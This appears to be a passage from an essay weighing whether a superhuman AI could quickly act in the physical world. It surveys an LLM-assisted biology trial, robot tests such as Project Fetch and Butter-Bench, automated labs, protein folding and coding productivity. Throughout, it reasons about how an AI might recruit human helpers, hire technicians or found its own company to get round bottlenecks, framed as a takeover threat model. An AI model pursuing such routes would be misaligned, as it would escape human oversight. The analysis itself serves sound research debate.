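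Skilled work is harder for an AI to direct. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of biology tasks without an instructor. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone. The others could also use the leading language models of summer 2025, with their safety filters turned off. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the main tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 and 12 per cent.

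So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with language models did tend to get further before they stopped. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Those models could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it, but they are unlikely to turn beginners into experts.

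Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. The models also made mistakes that beginners could not recognise, and 40 per cent of the people with access to them never uploaded a picture, so the models received only text from those people.

This is a problem for any AI that relies on people to do physical work, because it depends on how skilled and observant its helper is. It might avoid much of the problem by hiring an experienced technician instead of a beginner. An AI directing the work could also ask for a photograph at every step, whereas in this trial the beginners decided what to ask. The results are therefore weak evidence about a superhuman AI with money, and somewhat better evidence that good written advice does not quickly produce manual skill.

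### Why a toddler's skills are hard for machines

Robots would let an AI do without human helpers. The main difficulty is Moravec's paradox, that adult reasoning is easier for a machine than a toddler's perception and movement. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec explained this by the same evolutionary history that Brooks later cited. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy to us because we inherited an enormous amount of unconscious machinery for it. We have no such machinery for algebra, so we find it hard, even though a computer needs relatively little machinery to do it.

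Another reason is a shortage of training data. Language models learned from trillions of written words, but nobody has recorded touch on that scale, such as what people's fingertips feel as they tie their shoes. In 2025 the roboticist Ken Goldberg called this a 100,000-year data gap, because a person would need that long to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots can practise in simulations, but simulated cloth and food still behave differently from real cloth and food.

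Physical work also punishes small errors. If a job has *n* steps and a robot completes each one with probability *q*, independently of the others, it completes the whole job with probability

*q*ⁿ

A robot that succeeds at 95 per cent of its steps will finish a 20-step job only 36 per cent of the time. That rises to 82 per cent if it succeeds at 99 per cent of its steps, and to 98 per cent if it succeeds at 99.9 per cent. Software can often undo a mistake and try again, but a robot that drops a glass can't.

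### Claude and the robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether Claude could help people who knew little about robots. Two teams of four employees, one with Claude and one without, each tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both teams completed. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot. The other team read misleading advice online, abandoned the easiest method and eventually needed a hint.

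Neither team got its robot to bring the ball back by itself. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, so the organiser had to grab the robot. Later, the robot had trouble detecting its green ball on green artificial grass.

Ten months after the experiment, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working without a team, took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both teams had managed. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the team without it 361. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved commands, but Claude chose the methods and wrote the code.

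Claude still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to get it there. People had done this with the manufacturer's hand-held controller by watching where the ball went and adjusting each push. A researcher who knew more about robots also wrote a program to do it.

This very small experiment illustrates Moravec's paradox. Claude did hours of programming in minutes but failed at something a child could do with a joystick. The comparison has limits, because Anthropic was testing its own model on one robot, and most of the tasks were about software. But the result also supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does, since the robot could evidently fetch the ball when a person steered it.

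### How reliable are general-purpose robots?

Outside tests have found similar weaknesses. In October 2025 Andon Labs published Butter-Bench, which had language models control a robot vacuum cleaner on simple office errands, such as finding and delivering butter. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95 per cent. The models only had to plan and navigate, since the robot had no arms.

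Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that controls robot arms directly. In more than 300 trials, it succeeded at simple tasks roughly 20 to 50 per cent of the time without extra training. It often made sensible movements with objects it had not seen before, which older robots rarely did, but got stuck partway through a task. Newer models may well do better than those tested in 2025.

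Robots do best when the job stays the same. Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, says its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory over about 11 months. This suggests that a humanoid can be useful in a controlled setting, but a robot that can repeat one task can't necessarily handle a less predictable one, such as clearing a kitchen table.

Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligence must begin with sensing and acting, thinks hardware is a serious obstacle too. In a 2025 essay on humanoid robots, he pointed out that a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, and that companies were trying to teach robots dexterity mainly from videos, which don't record touch. If he is right, better software will help robots walk and push things before it helps them fasten buttons and tie shoelaces.

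There are also few robots for an AI to use. About 4.7 million industrial robots were working worldwide at the end of 2024, or roughly one for every 750 workers, and most were arms that performed a fixed job. Even if an AI solved robotics tomorrow, it would rely on people much more than on robots until factories built more machines.

### Laboratories that run their own experiments

Robots can work more easily in a laboratory than in a home, because engineers can arrange everything around the machines. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The model proposed mixtures for producing a protein outside living cells, the machines tested them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and lowered the cost of producing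 the protein by 40 per cent compared with the previous best method.

No human team could have tested so many mixtures by hand in that time. But GPT-5 needed three rounds and about two months just to beat the previous record. The machines could run thousands of tests at once, but the model had to wait for each round's results before it could learn from them. People also looked after the equipment and prepared supplies. Both companies had products to promote, and the method may not work as well for other proteins.

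Faster experiments also don't help if nobody interprets the results properly. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that an automated laboratory called A-Lab had made 41 of 58 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the measurements and concluded that it had not made any new materials. In many cases the software had misread the data, or the substance was already known. The Berkeley team defended its work, and the dispute lasted months, much longer than the experiments.

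### Can thinking replace experiments?

Robots and helpers let an AI act, but they don't make the world respond any faster. Kevin Kelly, who helped launch the magazine *Wired*, calls neglecting this fact "thinkism". *The Thinkism Fallacy*, an essay on his blog The Technium, defines it as the mistaken belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems.

Kelly gives the fullest version of the argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium). He says that nobody could find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing research, because it doesn't contain the answer. Someone has to do more experiments, and cells take days or months to react. He also says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a particle collider.

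Kelly thinks simulations can only partly replace physical experiments. A simulation can run faster than the real thing only if it leaves something out, and researchers have to check against reality whether the omission matters. This is true, but it may matter less than Kelly thinks, because a better mind might be better at finding what can be left out. Astronomers, for example, can predict an eclipse centuries ahead while ignoring almost everything about the Moon except its mass, position and motion. Kelly accepts that AI will greatly speed up science and objects only to the idea of instant progress.

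Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, adds that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Research effort on computer chips had to grow eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 to keep the chips' power growing at the same rate. A superhuman AI might find ideas that people miss, but it would also be left with the problems that people found hardest.

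Chollet reaches a similar conclusion by arguing from bottlenecks. In the essay that MIRI quotes, he calls software "just one cog in a bigger process" and says the rest of the economy puts a hard limit on how useful software can be.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain such limits by separating the invention of an AI method from the development of products that use it and people's adoption of those products. Invention can be fast while adoption stays slow, because organisations have to change how they work and learn what can go wrong. They compare AI with electricity. Factories could buy electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but most of the productivity gains came about forty years later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

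This argument is strongest for an AI that existing organisations have to adopt. An AI that started its own company could design it around itself, as factory owners eventually designed new factories around electricity. It would still need customers, suppliers and permits.

Yudkowsky replies that capable agents notice bottlenecks and deliberately work around them. Otherwise, he writes for MIRI, the world economy would have "run out of wheat in 1200 CE". He parodies the remark about the cog by imagining someone who dismisses the first humans, arguing that a chimpanzee is just one cog in the ecology and that the chimpanzee economy can't outgrow its food supply.

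In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of wheat within decades unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber demonstrated a way to do it in 1909, and the company BASF opened a factory in 1913. Intelligence did solve the problem, but only after BASF's chemists had run thousands of experiments to find a cheap catalyst and engineers had invented equipment that could withstand the pressure. A better chemist might have needed fewer experiments, but would probably still have needed some.

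Economic growth also gives Yudkowsky less support than it first seems to. At 3 per cent a year, the economy doubles about every 23 years. This exponential growth refutes the claim that bottlenecks stop progress, but it doesn't show that anyone can get round them in weeks.

### Protein folding since 2017

Protein folding, one of the problems on Yudkowsky's list, is a test for both sides. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Working out a single shape in a laboratory could take months or years. In 2017 Yudkowsky asked MIRI's readers to suppose that an agent could also solve the reverse problem, designing a protein with a chosen shape. He asked why the agent would then still depend on most of the human economy, and why it wouldn't build machines that copy themselves.

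DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem three years later. By 2022 it had predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. AlphaFold learned patterns that connect a protein's chain to its final shape, so it didn't have to simulate how the atoms move as the protein folds. Kelly's argument makes this kind of shortcut sound unlikely.

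But AlphaFold learned those patterns from about 170,000 protein shapes that scientists had measured over roughly fifty years. It could predict new ones quickly only after people had done those slow experiments. Many questions in biology, such as what a new drug does to the liver over ten years, have no comparable collection of measurements.

Researchers still need to check AlphaFold's predictions against measurements. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared them with experimental data in 2023 and concluded that researchers should treat the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses". Many were extremely accurate, but even some parts that AlphaFold marked as very reliable were wrong.

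The reverse problem, designing proteins, has also become much easier. In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues described BindCraft, a program that designs proteins to attach to a chosen target. Between 10 and 100 per cent of its designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target, whereas researchers using older methods often had to test thousands of candidates to find a few that worked. This large reduction in experiments supports Yudkowsky's point that a better method can shrink a bottleneck.

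The testing of one AI-designed drug supports Kelly. Insilico Medicine took about 18 months to choose a target for a lung disease and design a drug for it, using AI. Results from a trial in 71 patients appeared more than four years later. The drug looked promising, but the patients had taken it for only 12 weeks, and the company needed larger trials to find out whether it works. Even if choosing the target and designing the drug had taken no time, the process would have been only about 18 months shorter.

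AlphaFold has not led to the self-copying machines in Yudkowsky's question. That isn't a fair test of his claim, because he was imagining a general agent with its own plans, and AlphaFold does one job for human scientists. But it does show that solving protein folding was not enough by itself to produce such machines. Someone still has to work out what to build, make it, and find out how it behaves among the thousands of other molecules in a cell.

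### More code, but not many more releases

Programming should suit Yudkowsky's side of the argument better, because it doesn't involve waiting for cells to grow or concrete to set. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but that releases of finished software had risen by only 30 per cent.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what could cause such a gap. An increase of 180 per cent means 2.8 times as much coding. If we treat this as coding that is 2.8 times as fast, and suppose that everything else takes as long as before, then the share *p* of the work that consists of coding satisfies

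1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/2.8) = 1.3

This gives *p* ≈ 0.36. On these assumptions, coding was about a third of the work of producing a release, so even infinitely fast coding would increase releases by only 56 per cent. The rest of the work would include deciding what to make, reviewing the code, testing it and fixing what goes wrong.

The calculation is only illustrative. The 180 per cent figure is the highest estimate, and some of the extra code may be less useful than what programmers wrote before. Developers might also put more into each release instead of releasing more often. But if the figures are even roughly right, Chollet's bottlenecks appear in work done almost entirely on computers, and Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between a capability and its results applies there too.

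Yudkowsky could reply that reviewing and testing are also thinking, and that AI will speed them up next, as it did in the Bun project. But in that project, the copies of Claude had an old program to match. With a new product, developers can find out whether anybody wants it only after people have had time to use it.
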